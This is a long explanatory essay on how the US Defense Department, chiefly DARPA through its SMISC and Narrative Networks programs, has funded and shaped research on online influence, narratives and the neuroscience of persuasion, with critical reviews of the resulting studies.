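# Defense funding and the science of online influence

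## How the US military buys research on persuasion

The US Department of Defense has paid scientists to study persuasion since the Second World War. They study how messages spread, why some stories win people over, and how to tell when someone is trying to sway a crowd. Since 2011, computer scientists have done much of the work, because rumors, arguments and propaganda now leave a written trace on social media that software can collect and count. Universities do a good part of the research and publish the results in ordinary journals. This raises the question of whether researchers funded by the military study different things, or study them differently, than they would have with other money.

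An influence operation is an organized effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does, often with the source hidden. In 2016, for instance, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, used Facebook and Twitter accounts in the names of invented Americans to argue about US politics.

A narrative is a story, or a set of connected stories, that explains events and suggests how to judge or act on them. Al-Qaeda's recruiters, for example, said that Western armies had been at war with Islam since the Crusades, so a young man who joined the fight would be defending his own people.

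Computational social science uses large digital datasets, statistics and software to study social behavior. A researcher might collect ten million posts written after an earthquake and trace which accounts passed on a false rumor and how long a correction took to spread as widely.

A finding or tool is dual use if it can serve both protective and harmful purposes, or both defensive and offensive ones. Suppose the earthquake researcher also writes software that lists the people most likely to believe the rumor. A relief agency could use the list to decide whom to correct first, but someone starting another rumor could use it to choose targets.

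### Who pays

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the best known of the funders. The Defense Department created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. DARPA has no laboratories. About 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year and spend it mostly on outside contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62% of DARPA's research by value, and universities and colleges did 18%.

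The Army Research Laboratory, the Army's central laboratory, employs its own scientists and also pays for work at universities. The Office of Naval Research, which Congress set up in 1946, manages the Navy's science spending. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) reports to the Director of National Intelligence and follows DARPA's model, but serves the intelligence agencies. The Minerva Research Initiative, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates launched in 2008, pays university social scientists for unclassified research on security questions.

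The Defense Department supplies 46% of all federal money for university research in computer and information sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A computer scientist looking for federal support therefore has good reason to read the Pentagon's calls for proposals, whatever their subject.

### From an idea to a product

A DARPA program usually starts with one program manager. Managers come from universities and companies, stay three to five years, and arrive expecting to start something new. To win approval, a manager answers a standard list of questions: what are you trying to do, how do people do it today, what is new in your approach, who cares, and how will you check for success midway and at the end? The list is named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s, and DARPA still referred applicants to it in a recent call for proposals.

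A DARPA program manager needs approval from superiors to start a program, but not from other scientists. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, program managers generally inherit existing programs and choose projects largely by the rankings of a peer review panel. DARPA managers may consult such reviewers but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, are not required to. One manager's view of what is worth studying can therefore become a program worth tens of millions of dollars without approval from researchers in the field that will carry it out.

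The agency then issues a solicitation, a public call for research proposals. DARPA usually uses a broad agency announcement. In its guide for staff, DARPA (2023) tells managers to keep these announcements general and to use them only when they can expect proposals with varying technical approaches. A manager who wants a particular system built has to use another kind of call. An announcement for a single program still sets goals, metrics and thresholds, leaving applicants to choose the method.

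Before the deadline, managers typically hold a "Proposers Day" to explain what they want and let possible partners meet. They may also circulate a draft call and take applicants' comments on it. DARPA bars managers from replacing an applicant's ideas with their own or passing one applicant's ideas to a competitor.

The manager then divides the work into technical areas. The call for DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), for example, had separate areas for algorithms, data, and testing. DARPA expected several winners for algorithms and one each for data and testing. No single proposal could cover both algorithms and testing, which made it harder for a team to grade its own work, although the algorithm teams would still help define the metrics.

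DARPA judged proposals on three criteria, in descending order of importance: scientific and technical merit, contribution and relevance to the agency's mission, and realistic costs. Its mission is to keep the US military technologically superior and protect the country from technological surprise. Government reviewers judged each proposal on its own instead of ranking it against the others, and the agency kept the right to fund only part of a proposal. DARPA calls the universities, companies and laboratories that win awards "performers".

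Managers set milestones for each phase before a program begins, and continued funding depends on each team's progress toward them. DARPA scheduled four evaluations for SMISC over about three years, along with monthly progress reports and two meetings a year for all the teams. The program's estimated budget was $42 million. A manager who loses faith in a project can end it quickly and spend the money elsewhere. This gives teams much less freedom than an ordinary academic grant, and a strong reason to work on whatever the tests measure.

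The last step is transition, the handover of a research product to a military or intelligence user. DARPA prepares for it from the start. For SMISC, it wanted performers to deliver their software and source code and to let the government use them for at least government purposes. When judging proposals, it also considered whether a team's ownership claims would get in the way of transition. The future user may also be involved early. In 2012, according to DARPA's *Contract Management* page, the military services made most of the agency's awards on its behalf and helped move the results to the troops.

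### Budget codes and the right to publish

The Pentagon sorts its research funding by type of work, using codes that begin with 6. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions. Basic research, code 6.1, seeks knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research, code 6.2, looks for ways to meet "a recognized and specific need" and may work toward prototypes, but does not extend to developing a particular system. Code 6.3 covers prototypes for field trials. In 2021 DARPA had 15% of its budget in 6.1, 39% in 6.2 and 44% in 6.3.

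These labels are a poor guide to how practical a project is. DARPA budgeted SMISC entirely as 6.1, the category for research with no application in mind, yet asked performers for "automated and semi-automated operator support tools".

The code largely determines who may publish. In 1985 the Reagan administration, worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American science, considered how tightly to control university research and decided in favor of openness. Its National Security Decision Directive 189 defined "fundamental research" as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and directed agencies to leave those results unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that needs secrecy must classify the work, and must consider doing so before it makes the award.

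The Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), a memorandum by Under Secretary Ashton Carter, uses the budget codes to define which research counts as fundamental. All 6.1 research under grants and contracts counts, whether a university or a company does it. Research under 6.2 counts if it takes place on a university campus, except in rare cases where it is likely to reveal the performance of critical military systems. Under the terms DARPA set out in 2011, a company doing 6.2 research needed the agency's written approval before publishing anything, and had to allow four weeks for an answer. A professor and a contractor could therefore run much the same study in the same program, but only the contractor would need permission to publish it.

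DARPA expected all the SMISC research to be fundamental and planned no publication restrictions. That is why so much military-funded work on persuasion is open to anyone, including foreign propagandists. The "fundamental" label protects only researchers' freedom to report results, and gives them no say over which questions the agency funds.

Recent changes have affected collaborators more than publications. In March 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, revised the matrix its agencies use to screen fundamental research proposals for security risks. *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, identifies foreign influence as the target. The department also ordered a group of universities to audit their foreign collaborations and report by August 31, 2026, or lose eligibility for future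 funding.

### Troy, Revere and Camelot

The US military was interested in the science of persuasion long before social media. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland ran experiments for the US Army on its *Why We Fight* films and found that the films taught soldiers facts but did little to increase their motivation to fight. *Science of Coercion*, Simpson's history of communication research, estimates that military, intelligence and propaganda agencies spent tens of millions of dollars in the first decades of the Cold War, funding dozens of leading social scientists. Historians disagree about how much the money influenced these scientists' work.

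Some of the projects were large. For Project Troy, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled thirty scientists and other experts under a contract with the State Department to look for every means, conventional or not, of getting through the Iron Curtain. They reported in February 1951. In Project Revere, the Air Force paid the University of Washington to study how leaflets spread a message through a population. Twenty full-time researchers spent two and a half years on it and dropped millions of leaflets over thirty towns, according to Grey Dynamics' *Project Revere*.

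Project Camelot was more ambitious but never got past planning. Rohde (2007) reconstructs it from the archives in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*. The Special Operations Research Office, which American University in Washington ran with Army money, proposed to build a model that could predict when a society would break into violent conflict and what intervention would prevent it. The planners wanted 21 case studies of internal wars since 1940, then close study of five countries that looked vulnerable, then a final test on one. They expected to spend $4 million to $6 million over three to four years.

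In the spring of 1965 an anthropologist, Hugo Nutini, discussed Project Camelot with scholars in Chile and told them that the National Science Foundation was funding it. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who had turned down an invitation to take part, had a document naming the Army as sponsor and showed it to Chilean academics. The Chilean press called the project a Pentagon plot. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it on July 8, 1965, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to open.

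Rohde blames the affair on a turf war between the State and Defense Departments, and has good evidence, though other historians have treated it as the moment when scholars turned against military patronage. State Department officials had already objected in May to a planned study of French-Canadian separatism, and one of them wrote privately that the Chilean uproar allowed "direct action against danger we suspected but were unable to prove". The aftermath also fits Rohde's explanation. The State Department gained a council to review government-sponsored research abroad, and in its first two years the council refused 6 studies out of 284. It usually handled sensitive projects through more secrecy or closer supervision. Distrust lasted longer in Chile, where a sociologist in Santiago said in *A Year After Camelot* (Diuguid, 1966) that since the affair "we are very careful" about visiting Americans.

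### Iraq, Afghanistan and the Arab Spring

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan revived the demand. US commanders were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians and recruited from them, and they knew little about what those civilians believed or whom they trusted. In 2007 the Army began to hire anthropologists again, for a program called the Human Terrain System that attached social scientists to combat units. *Letter in Protest of SORO*, a page in the archive of American University, which had hosted Camelot, links the program to Camelot. Minerva followed in 2008. DARPA took up the psychology of the problem, and its *Narrative Networks* lists among its questions why some narrative themes succeed in building support for terrorism.

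In early 2011, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt brought down their governments. They used Facebook and Twitter to organize and to show the world what was happening. DARPA published its social media call that July. It did not mention the uprisings when it explained the call's background, so only the timing suggests a connection. DARPA did predict that social media would change conflict as profoundly as earlier communications revolutions had.

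| Program | Launch or first call |
|---|---|
| Minerva Research Initiative | 2008 |
| Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) | 2011 |
| Narrative Networks | 2011 |
| Media Forensics (MediFor) | 2015 |
| Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior (SocialSim) | 2017 |
| Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) | 2019 |
| Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) | 2020 |

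## How a call for proposals set the questions: DARPA's social media program of 2011

DARPA published its call for proposals for the Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) program on July 14, 2011. Rand Waltzman had created the program and was its manager. About six years later, in *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program*, he wrote of "the basic research agenda and rationale that I set forth" in the call, and judged that both still held. This is a large claim for one official to make about a field that was already busy, but it can be checked against the papers that came out of the program.

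An AFP story, *Pentagon looks to social media as new battlefield* (2011), linked the call to that year's Arab uprisings. It reported that some senior officers had spoken privately of shaping outcomes in the Arab world through Twitter, Facebook or YouTube, but did not say these officers had any part in the program.

### The four goals

DARPA wanted software that would help military staff to:

1. track how ideas, or "memes", form, develop and spread, and spot deceptive messages and misinformation;
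2. recognize persuasion campaigns and influence operations across social media sites and communities;
3. identify who is taking part in a campaign and what they intend, and measure the campaign's effects;
4. answer an adversary's influence operations with counter-messages.

DARPA gave one example of the problem, without naming the person or country involved. Rumors about a person's location had spread online, and people began calling for a crowd to storm the place. Officials who happened to be watching sent out messages that dispelled the rumors, and nobody attacked. DARPA complained that the officials had been lucky, and it wanted tools that would make such interventions routine.

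A researcher can work on the first three goals with public posts and a computer, but the fourth requires sending messages to people and seeing what they do. It is also the vaguest, because DARPA did not say in 2011 who counted as an adversary or whether the counter-messages had to be true. A later program summary, DARPA's *SMISC*, says that the tools would counter deception "with truthful information". The call listed "automated content generation" and "bots in social media" among the technologies relevant to the fourth goal, so DARPA may have been thinking of using bots as well as catching them.

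For the third goal, DARPA told the teams writing the algorithms to develop measures of how effective "strategic communication and influence operations" are. "Strategic communication" is the military's term for its own coordinated messaging. Such measures also have two uses. Analysts need them to tell a dangerous campaign from a harmless one, and a campaign's organizers could use them to improve it.

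### A closed network and a red team

Software that detects propaganda is hard to test on the open internet because nobody has a complete list of which posts are propaganda. DARPA proposed building a separate environment to avoid this problem. One option was a closed social network of two to five thousand people, possibly all employed by a single company, university or government body, who would agree to use it for much of their social media activity and to take part in experiments. The other was an online role-playing game with tens of thousands of consenting players, in which social media would be central.

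A red team, a group that plays the enemy, would then run influence campaigns inside this environment. The team responsible for testing would plant messages in the live data, and the other teams would use their software to look for them. Since the testers would know what they had planted, they could count hits and false alarms. DARPA planned to judge progress by this test and by measures tailored to each team's algorithms.

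An obvious weakness of the design is that colleagues who have agreed to be observed may not argue or fall for rumors as strangers on Twitter do. The design would also have favored campaigns that a red team could invent and plant within a few years over slower ones, such as a movement that builds trust for a decade before asking for anything.

At least one team did build its own, much smaller network. Georgia Tech researchers studied how false news spreads by asking 61 volunteers to use a platform called FaceFriend, according to Engadget's *DARPA funded studies to see how you use social networks* (2014). By early 2015 DARPA was testing its teams on Twitter instead, in the contest described in *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016).

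### Tools from a basic research budget

DARPA was using $42 million of basic research money to pay for practical tools, so academics who took part were judged by both journal reviewers and DARPA. Journal reviewers look for a general finding about people or networks and rarely care whether anyone else can run the code. DARPA wanted documentation within a month of each software delivery, detailed enough for others to "replicate and test the designs".

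The demands of DARPA and of academic publishing partly overlapped. DARPA required technical papers, so a professor who published was also fulfilling part of the contract. But it excluded research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements", and most academic papers improve only a little on earlier ones. It also asked applicants to set measurable milestones, quantitative if possible, before they knew what they would find. This made it safer to propose a question that a team could answer measurably by the next evaluation than one that might take years to produce results.

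Some teams could divide the work. The company SentiMetrix led a project named COSMIC, which was to track opinion, forecast how far a message would reach, and counteract its spread using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The plan included game theory because it assumed an intelligent opponent who would try to guess the analysts' next move. The finished system was to show analysts the best places to "interact with the population via social media" and estimate the effect of doing so.

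This is the fourth goal in full, but the university's share of it looked quite different. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), a subcontractor, was to build a database that could handle social media data at scale, collect and categorize the data as it came in, and develop ways to display it. A computer scientist could do this work and publish on it without studying persuasion.

### What the money bought

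Waltzman says the program's final cost was about $50 million over roughly four years and that it produced more than 200 published papers. Waltzman also says it supported no classified work "of any kind", although the call had included instructions for classified proposals. Waltzman is openly proud of the program and so not a neutral source, but the number of papers is plausible, since two of the university teams list 72 between them.

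Less is known about where the money went. Engadget, citing the *Guardian*, reported that by July 2014 about $8.9 million had gone through IBM to various researchers and $9.6 million through educational institutions. IBM thus handled nearly half of the spending that reporters could trace.

The program's papers are easier to find than its tools. DARPA (2014) set up a website, the Open Catalog, to share research results, and for many programs it listed both publications and software there. The catalog's underlying data include a publications file for SMISC but no software file. Performers may have delivered software to the government without releasing it publicly.

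### Sorting the papers by goal

Waltzman's bibliography dates from April 2015, and Waltzman describes it as partial. The lists from the two university teams are a smaller sample, but they allow a rough test of how closely the research followed the call. *Situational Awareness for Social Media* (Galstyan, Lerman and colleagues, 2016), the final report of the University of Southern California team, lists 60 papers, one of them twice. Indiana University's *Detecting Early Signature of Persuasion in Information Cascades (DESPIC)* lists 13.

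The table sorts these 72 papers by title alone, placing each under the goal its title most closely matches. Papers on sentiment and opinion go under the first goal because DARPA put those subjects there. Papers on bots go under the second because Galstyan and colleagues describe the bot contest as a test of whether teams could detect influence operations. "None" covers titles that name only a statistical or mathematical method, or a subject such as email, recommendation systems or the places where people "check in".

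| Goal | Southern California | Indiana | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How ideas and opinions form and spread | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| 2. Recognizing campaigns and influence operations | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3. Participants, their behavior and influence | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| 4. Counter-messaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 59 | 13 | 72 |

Another reader might move a few papers between the first and third goals, but would have trouble finding any that belong under the fourth. More than half of the Southern California papers fit none of the goals. They include papers on a method for telling cause from effect in statistical data and on how people handle too much email.

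Sorting the papers by title probably makes the research look less relevant than it was. The title of one of the 32 papers, on a method called Sparse-GEV, mentions only extreme values in time series, but Galstyan and colleagues explain that they developed the method to predict "buzz", the sudden bursts of attention that make online activity hard to forecast. They also count CorEx, a general technique for finding hidden patterns in data, among their most important contributions because social media data are so messy.

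DARPA's own wording was even looser. Its list of relevant technologies included "graph analytics/probabilistic reasoning" and "network dynamics modeling", which could cover almost any paper about networks. Under a call that broad, researchers could largely continue what they were already doing. Both teams answered the same call, so its wording cannot explain why all of Indiana's papers fit a goal and most of Southern California's did not. Indiana had proposed a single system for catching persuasion campaigns early, while Southern California had three lines of research, each with a good deal of general machine learning.

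### Contagion, leaders and strangers

The Southern California team's work on contagion is typical of research on the first goal. Researchers often assume that information spreads like a disease, with some chance of infection at each contact with an informed friend. Studies of social media had found that seeing a message again did not have the effect this model predicts. Galstyan and colleagues compared how users of two sites responded to repeated exposure, and took into account where each message appeared on the screen, since new posts push older ones down and people often miss what they would have to scroll to see. After accounting for visibility, they found that the more often people saw something, the more likely they were to pass it on, and that they were more likely still if the site showed how many of their friends had already done so.

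The team's work on leadership belongs to the third goal and is much more abstract. It models a discussion among *N* people, each of whom is either speaking or silent at any moment. A person speaks when the influence of those who have just spoken passes a threshold, which the researchers set at 1. They write that influence as

wᵢ(t+1) = [1 − mᵢ(t)] · q · Σⱼ τᵢⱼ(t) mⱼ(t)

Here mⱼ is 1 if person *j* is speaking and 0 if not, τᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s attention that goes to *j*, and *q* is the greatest influence anyone can have. Each person's shares add up to 1, because attention is limited. The first factor resets the influence to zero after someone speaks, so nobody can talk without pausing. People then shift their attention toward those who speak. In a more detailed version, they also favor speakers with high credibility, which grows when others listen and declines with silence.

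In the model, leaders can emerge even though everyone starts with equal credibility and randomly divided attention. Galstyan and colleagues define leaders as people who influence others more than others influence them and who, if blocked, leave the group less active. The team suggests that finding such people could help with viral marketing, or with speeding up or blocking the adoption of an innovation. The model is theoretical sociology, far from a tool that an officer could use.

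Some SMISC researchers messaged "unwitting participants" to see how they would respond, according to The Next Web's *The US military runs studies on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit* (2014), which summarized a report in the *Guardian*. *Who Will Retweet This?* (2014) describes an experiment that fits this account, although this does not prove that DARPA paid for it. The researchers asked 3,761 strangers on Twitter to pass on a message about public safety or bird flu. They used the responses to build one model that predicted who would agree and another that predicted whether a person would do it within a given time.

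In tests on data the researchers had already collected, picking people with these models at least doubled the retweet rate compared with two simpler methods. In a live trial, it almost doubled the rate. A related study, *Recommending Targeted Strangers from Whom to Solicit Information on Social Media* (2014), used people's past behavior on Twitter to choose strangers who were likely to answer a question.

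This kind of research comes close to the missing fourth goal, because answering a rumor quickly requires people who will pass on the reply. Researchers in the program made the connection themselves in a passage that Engadget quotes. When anti-government messages spread, they wrote, a government "would want to spread counter messages" and so would look for people likely to share them. "Anti-government messages" is a much wider category than the "adversary influence operations" DARPA had written of, and could include citizens' complaints about their own government.

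### Old questions and new ones

Many of the questions were older than the program. In the 1950s, the Air Force had used leaflets to study how a message moves through a population. The Southern California team's leadership research starts from a decades-old theory that news reaches most people through opinion leaders, and Galstyan and colleagues credit quantitative sociology for the idea of thresholds. DARPA itself told applicants to study how behavior changes over time because recent research had found that fixed maps of who is connected to whom were often misleading.

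The Southern California award began on January 9, 2012. The team presented a paper on information transfer in social media in Lyon that April, and by the end of August it had published or presented seven papers that it credited to the grant. Research seldom goes from idea to print that fast, so at least some of these projects must have been under way or nearly so before the money arrived.

The call had a clearer effect on how researchers described their work. Galstyan and colleagues state their aims in phrases very close to DARPA's: "automated and semi-automated tools" to follow memes, detect misinformation and recognize participants' "activities and intent". These aims cover DARPA's first three goals but not the fourth. The group's papers range much more widely than these aims. Grant applicants generally adopt a funder's vocabulary, so the similar wording is weak evidence that DARPA changed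 what the researchers studied.

The second goal offers the best evidence that DARPA steered the research. Indiana University called the early detection of persuasion campaigns an open problem, because a campaign that has just begun leaves few posts to analyze and looks much like a genuine groundswell. The team's papers from 2013 and 2014 are about memes, trends and protest movements, and all six of its papers on campaigns and bots appeared in 2016 and 2017. This order fits the idea that the team started with familiar problems and moved toward the one DARPA was paying it to solve. But covert campaigns were also becoming a bigger public issue in those years, and slow publication may explain part of the delay.

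The call gave counter-messaging as much prominence as the other three goals, but neither university team published a paper whose title mentions it. One possible reason is that experiments on changing minds need human subjects, and DARPA required a plan for ethics review of any such research, whereas an archive of old tweets is much easier to work with. The closed network was supposed to supply willing subjects, and the one experimental network in the press reports had 61. Academics may also have preferred to avoid the topic. Or the work may have gone mostly to companies such as SentiMetrix, which could deliver it to DARPA as software and reports that would not appear in a count of university papers.

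## The attempt to measure the power of stories in the brain

Researchers in DARPA's social media program mostly studied how messages travel, and learned much less about why a message changes one reader's mind but not another's. DARPA took up that question in a second program, Narrative Networks, managed by William Casebeer, partly by studying hormones and brain activity. DARPA's *Narrative Networks (N2)* (2011) announced a workshop on "sensing narrative influence" in June 2011, and the agency published its call for proposals on October 7.

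DARPA argued that stories matter to security because they shape memory, emotion and people's sense of who belongs to their group. A story could therefore change the course of an insurgency or draw someone into a violent movement. DARPA also hoped to learn how stories contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder.

### What DARPA asked for

The first of the program's three technical areas was narrative analysis, which breaks a story into parts such as characters, goals, events and the conclusion a listener is meant to draw. An analyst of al-Qaeda's recruiting story would record Western armies as the attackers, Muslims as the victims and the recruit as the rescuer. News reports about different wars can fit this pattern without sharing many words, so a keyword search would miss the connection. Analysts often disagree about what a story means, and DARPA wanted methods rigorous enough for other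 researchers to repeat.

The second area was neurobiology. DARPA asked how stories affect hormones, memory, emotions such as disgust and outrage, moral judgment, and the way people reason about each other. On moral judgment, it wanted to know which features of a story are most likely to change a listener's view of someone's guilt or innocence, and what happens in the brain when that view changes.

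In the third area, teams would build computer models of influence and sensors to supply the models with data. DARPA wanted a model "twice as effective as existing methods at forecasting influence". Teams could test it on the success of advertisements, films or public relations campaigns, or on how people received disaster relief.

DARPA let applicants propose the measure of success, and that choice greatly affects what meeting the target would mean. Suppose an existing method picks the more successful of two advertisements 60% of the time. Doubling that accuracy is impossible, but a team that counted only the margin over a coin toss could claim to have doubled it, from 10 percentage points to 20, by reaching 70%. Or suppose existing methods explain 5% of the differences in how people respond to a story. A model that explained 10% would meet the target but still be nearly useless for predicting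 what any one person will do.

The sensors were meant to detect signs of influence such as widening pupils, sweating, shifts of gaze and tiny facial movements, or even chemical compounds from the nervous system. DARPA "highly encouraged" projects that relied solely on "standoff/non-invasive/non-detectable sensors" ("standoff" means at a distance). With such sensors, an officer could secretly monitor a crowd listening to a preacher and judge whether the sermon was influencing them.

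DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each. Researchers had the first phase to work out how stories affect the brain before they had to start turning their findings into prototypes, which were due in the second.

### Mary, Ramon and Freight

One funded experiment came fairly close to what DARPA wanted because it tried to connect people's bodily responses to a story with what they did next. Advanced Brain Monitoring, a California company, ran it under a subcontract from Boeing. *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* (Correa, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports the results and credits the Narrative Networks program. The researchers showed 49 adults a video of a professional storyteller. A headset recorded their brains' electrical activity, and other electrodes recorded their heartbeats.

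The story follows Mary, a night janitor who stands up to a powerful man named Ramon. He later attacks her with a rock, and Freight, a man with a mental disability, rescues her. One version ends with Ramon serving three weeks in jail and Mary and Freight getting the help they need. In the other, people hail Ramon as a hero, Freight goes to prison and the authorities deport Mary. After the video, viewers could donate to a charity related to the story's themes, and 17 of the 49 did.

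Everyone watched one version or the other, so the experiment cannot show that the story made anyone give. Some of the 17 donors might have given anyway. The donors also scored higher than the others on questionnaires about empathy, sympathy and dutifulness, so their brain and heart responses may partly reflect their personalities rather than the story's effect.

Correa and colleagues report that brain and heart measurements explained 88% of the variation in how much people gave, compared with 36% for personality and 28% for viewers' own reactions to the story. But the researchers fitted 19 variables, each a blend of many measurements, to data from only 49 people. Nineteen columns of random numbers would on average explain about 40% of the variation in a group that size, because a model with that many variables can fit chance patterns. The 88% figure includes a correction for the number of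 variables, but not for selecting them with the same data.

Two other results in the paper suggest that the figure is fragile. An analysis combining all the measures explained only 41% of the variation, although extra information should not make people harder to predict. Among the donors alone, viewers' reactions explained more of the variation (65%) than brain and heart measurements did (36%), the reverse of the result for all viewers.

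The researchers warn that their models of the donors alone may have fitted quirks of a small sample, and they ask for the study to be repeated with more people. The warning applies at least as strongly to the 19-variable model. The researchers still suggest that such measurements could help with "understanding and possibly even manipulating behaviors". Two of them owned shares in the company, which could profit from the findings.

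### Stories about protected values

Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) studied protected, or sacred, values, which people refuse to compromise on whatever the benefit. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Neurobiology of Narrative Framing* lists the project under Narrative Networks for 2012 to 2015. An early conference abstract by Gimbel, Kaplan and colleagues (2013), *Neural responses to narratives framed with sacred values*, gives a DARPA grant number. By then, 30 Americans had read stories from personal blogs in which writers justified something they had done wrong. Brain regions that link emotion, thought and action were more active when readers thought a writer was appealing to a sacred value.

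The team then compared cultures by scanning 78 American, Chinese and Iranian readers (Kaplan, Gimbel and colleagues, 2017, *Processing Narratives Concerning Protected Values*). The researchers used software to sort through 20 million blog posts and narrowed them down to 40 stories, about subjects such as an affair, an abortion, a fight or crossing a picket line (Perkins, 2016, *Belief in core values triggers a 'default-mode network' in the brain*). Each person read the stories in their own language inside a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain.

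Stories that readers said involved a protected value produced more activity in the default mode network, a set of connected brain regions that is also active when people aren't paying attention to the outside world. On average, the Iranian readers showed the largest response and the Chinese readers the smallest.

This finding describes how people read stories and doesn't show whether the stories persuaded them. A supporter and an opponent of abortion may both respond strongly to the same blog post, one because she agrees with it and the other because it makes her angry. The default mode network does too many things for researchers to distinguish the two reactions from its activity. To show persuasion, they would have to ask people their views before and after reading, and compare any change with the change in people who read something else.

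The same difficulty applies to a related study of 90 readers. USC's *Found in translation* reports that researchers could tell from a brain scan which story someone was reading, in any of the three languages. The university described this as, in effect, reading the participants' minds. The result is impressive, but an interrogator or propagandist would usually know which story a person had just heard and would want to know whether they believed it.

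### Oxytocin and advertisements

DARPA's call named oxytocin, a hormone that earlier research had linked to empathy and generosity. *Oxytocin Increases the Influence of Public Service Advertisements* (Lin, Grewal and colleagues, 2013) tested the hormone's role in persuasion, though it is not confirmed that DARPA paid for the study. The researchers randomly assigned 40 men to receive a nasal spray of either oxytocin or salt water. The men then watched 16 short advertisements about smoking, drinking, speeding and global warming. After each one, they could earn $5 by answering an easy question and give part of it to a related charity.

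The men on oxytocin donated after 33% of the advertisements, and the others after 21%. Because the men were randomly assigned to receive the hormone, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the brain scans, though each group had only 20 men. The paper is also inconsistent about the explanation. According to its abstract, oxytocin increased concern for the people in the advertisements by 17%, but in the comparison of all the participants, the oxytocin group showed slightly less concern.

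Broadcasters cannot give their viewers an oxytocin spray, so it matters more whether a message can raise oxytocin by itself. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues took blood from 38 men and women before and after they watched a 59-second anti-smoking advertisement. Average oxytocin did not rise, and changes in oxytocin alone did not predict who gave. The researchers then looked at the 12 people whose oxytocin and ACTH, a hormone used as a sign of attention, had both risen. These 12 gave an average of $3.75, against $1.04 for the other 26. The researchers say they had predicted that both hormones would have to rise, which makes the result more credible. But the 12 gave only about $45 in total, so a few generous people could account for most of the gap.

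Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find. In a study of 38 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation is 0.15, most studies of that size will miss it. Those that detect it will report a correlation more than twice as large, and they are the most likely to be published.

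### The Arizona State project and the missing result

Arizona State University's project would have tested persuasion more directly. Steven Corman, a professor of communication, led it. The title page of his progress report, *Toward Narrative Disruptors and Inductors* (2012), lists the project's value as $6,081,622, and DARPA's grant document links it to the October 2011 call. According to *Mapping the Narrative Comprehension Network and its Persuasive Effects*, from the ASU Center for Strategic Communication, the researchers used brain imaging to see whether a new story activates memories of a similar story the culture already tells, and whether this makes the new story more persuasive. If so, a rumor about foreign soldiers might be more convincing to people who grew up with stories of the Crusades.

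Arizona State University's *Center for Strategic Communication* lists the project as complete but gives no findings, and published results are hard to find. How long the project ran is also unclear. The center's page describes three years of research, but the project's own page dates it from fall 2012 to winter 2013. A progress report for spring 2013, which the government released to The Black Vault, a website that collects such documents, is still labeled "Phase I". DARPA may have stopped the work after one phase, but neither page says so.

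There is no public evidence that any team met the "twice as effective" target. DARPA's summary of the finished program reports no results. Another contractor, the software company Charles River Analytics, announced a contract to model, with Georgia Tech's help, how narratives affect behavior, but the announcement describes only plans. The experiments on donations and protected values did not compare a new forecast with an existing one on people the researchers had not already studied, which is the least the target would require. They also used conspicuous headsets and scanners, so they did little to advance DARPA's goal of undetectable sensors. A team could have met either goal in work that DARPA never made public.

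### Later research on stories and the brain

There is now less doubt about whether stories persuade than about how they do it. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* (2022), a study of terrorist propaganda, reviews the evidence. Some experiments found that stories change beliefs, others found no effect, and in a few cases readers moved away from the story's point of view. But analyses that pooled many experiments found, without needing brain scans, that stories do shift beliefs, intentions and behavior in the intended direction.

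Brain researchers have since pursued new questions more than they have repeated the old experiments. *Functional Brain Connectivity During Narrative Processing Relates to Transportation and Story Influence* (2021), a study from USC, still describes why stories persuade as "unclear". *Oxytocin Release Increases With Age and Is Associated With Life Satisfaction* (2022) links oxytocin to generous behavior in people who had watched a video about a two-year-old with cancer.

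*Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* (2024) comes closer to DARPA's original concern. The researchers showed people Islamic State propaganda and measured how closely different viewers' brain activity rose and fell together. Viewers rated videos that promised personal glory as more persuasive when their activity matched more closely in a region associated with reward. For videos with a more social appeal, higher ratings went with closer matches in regions people use to think about other minds. If this holds up, no single brain signal marks persuasion, and a sensor would need to detect different signals for different stories. Rating a recruitment video as persuasive also doesn't mean that a viewer would join the group.

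*Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* (2026) describes evidence that brain responses to the same story vary with a listener's empathy, political beliefs and expectations. An officer pointing a sensor at a crowd would therefore need to know a good deal about the people in it to interpret the readings.

### Back to the text

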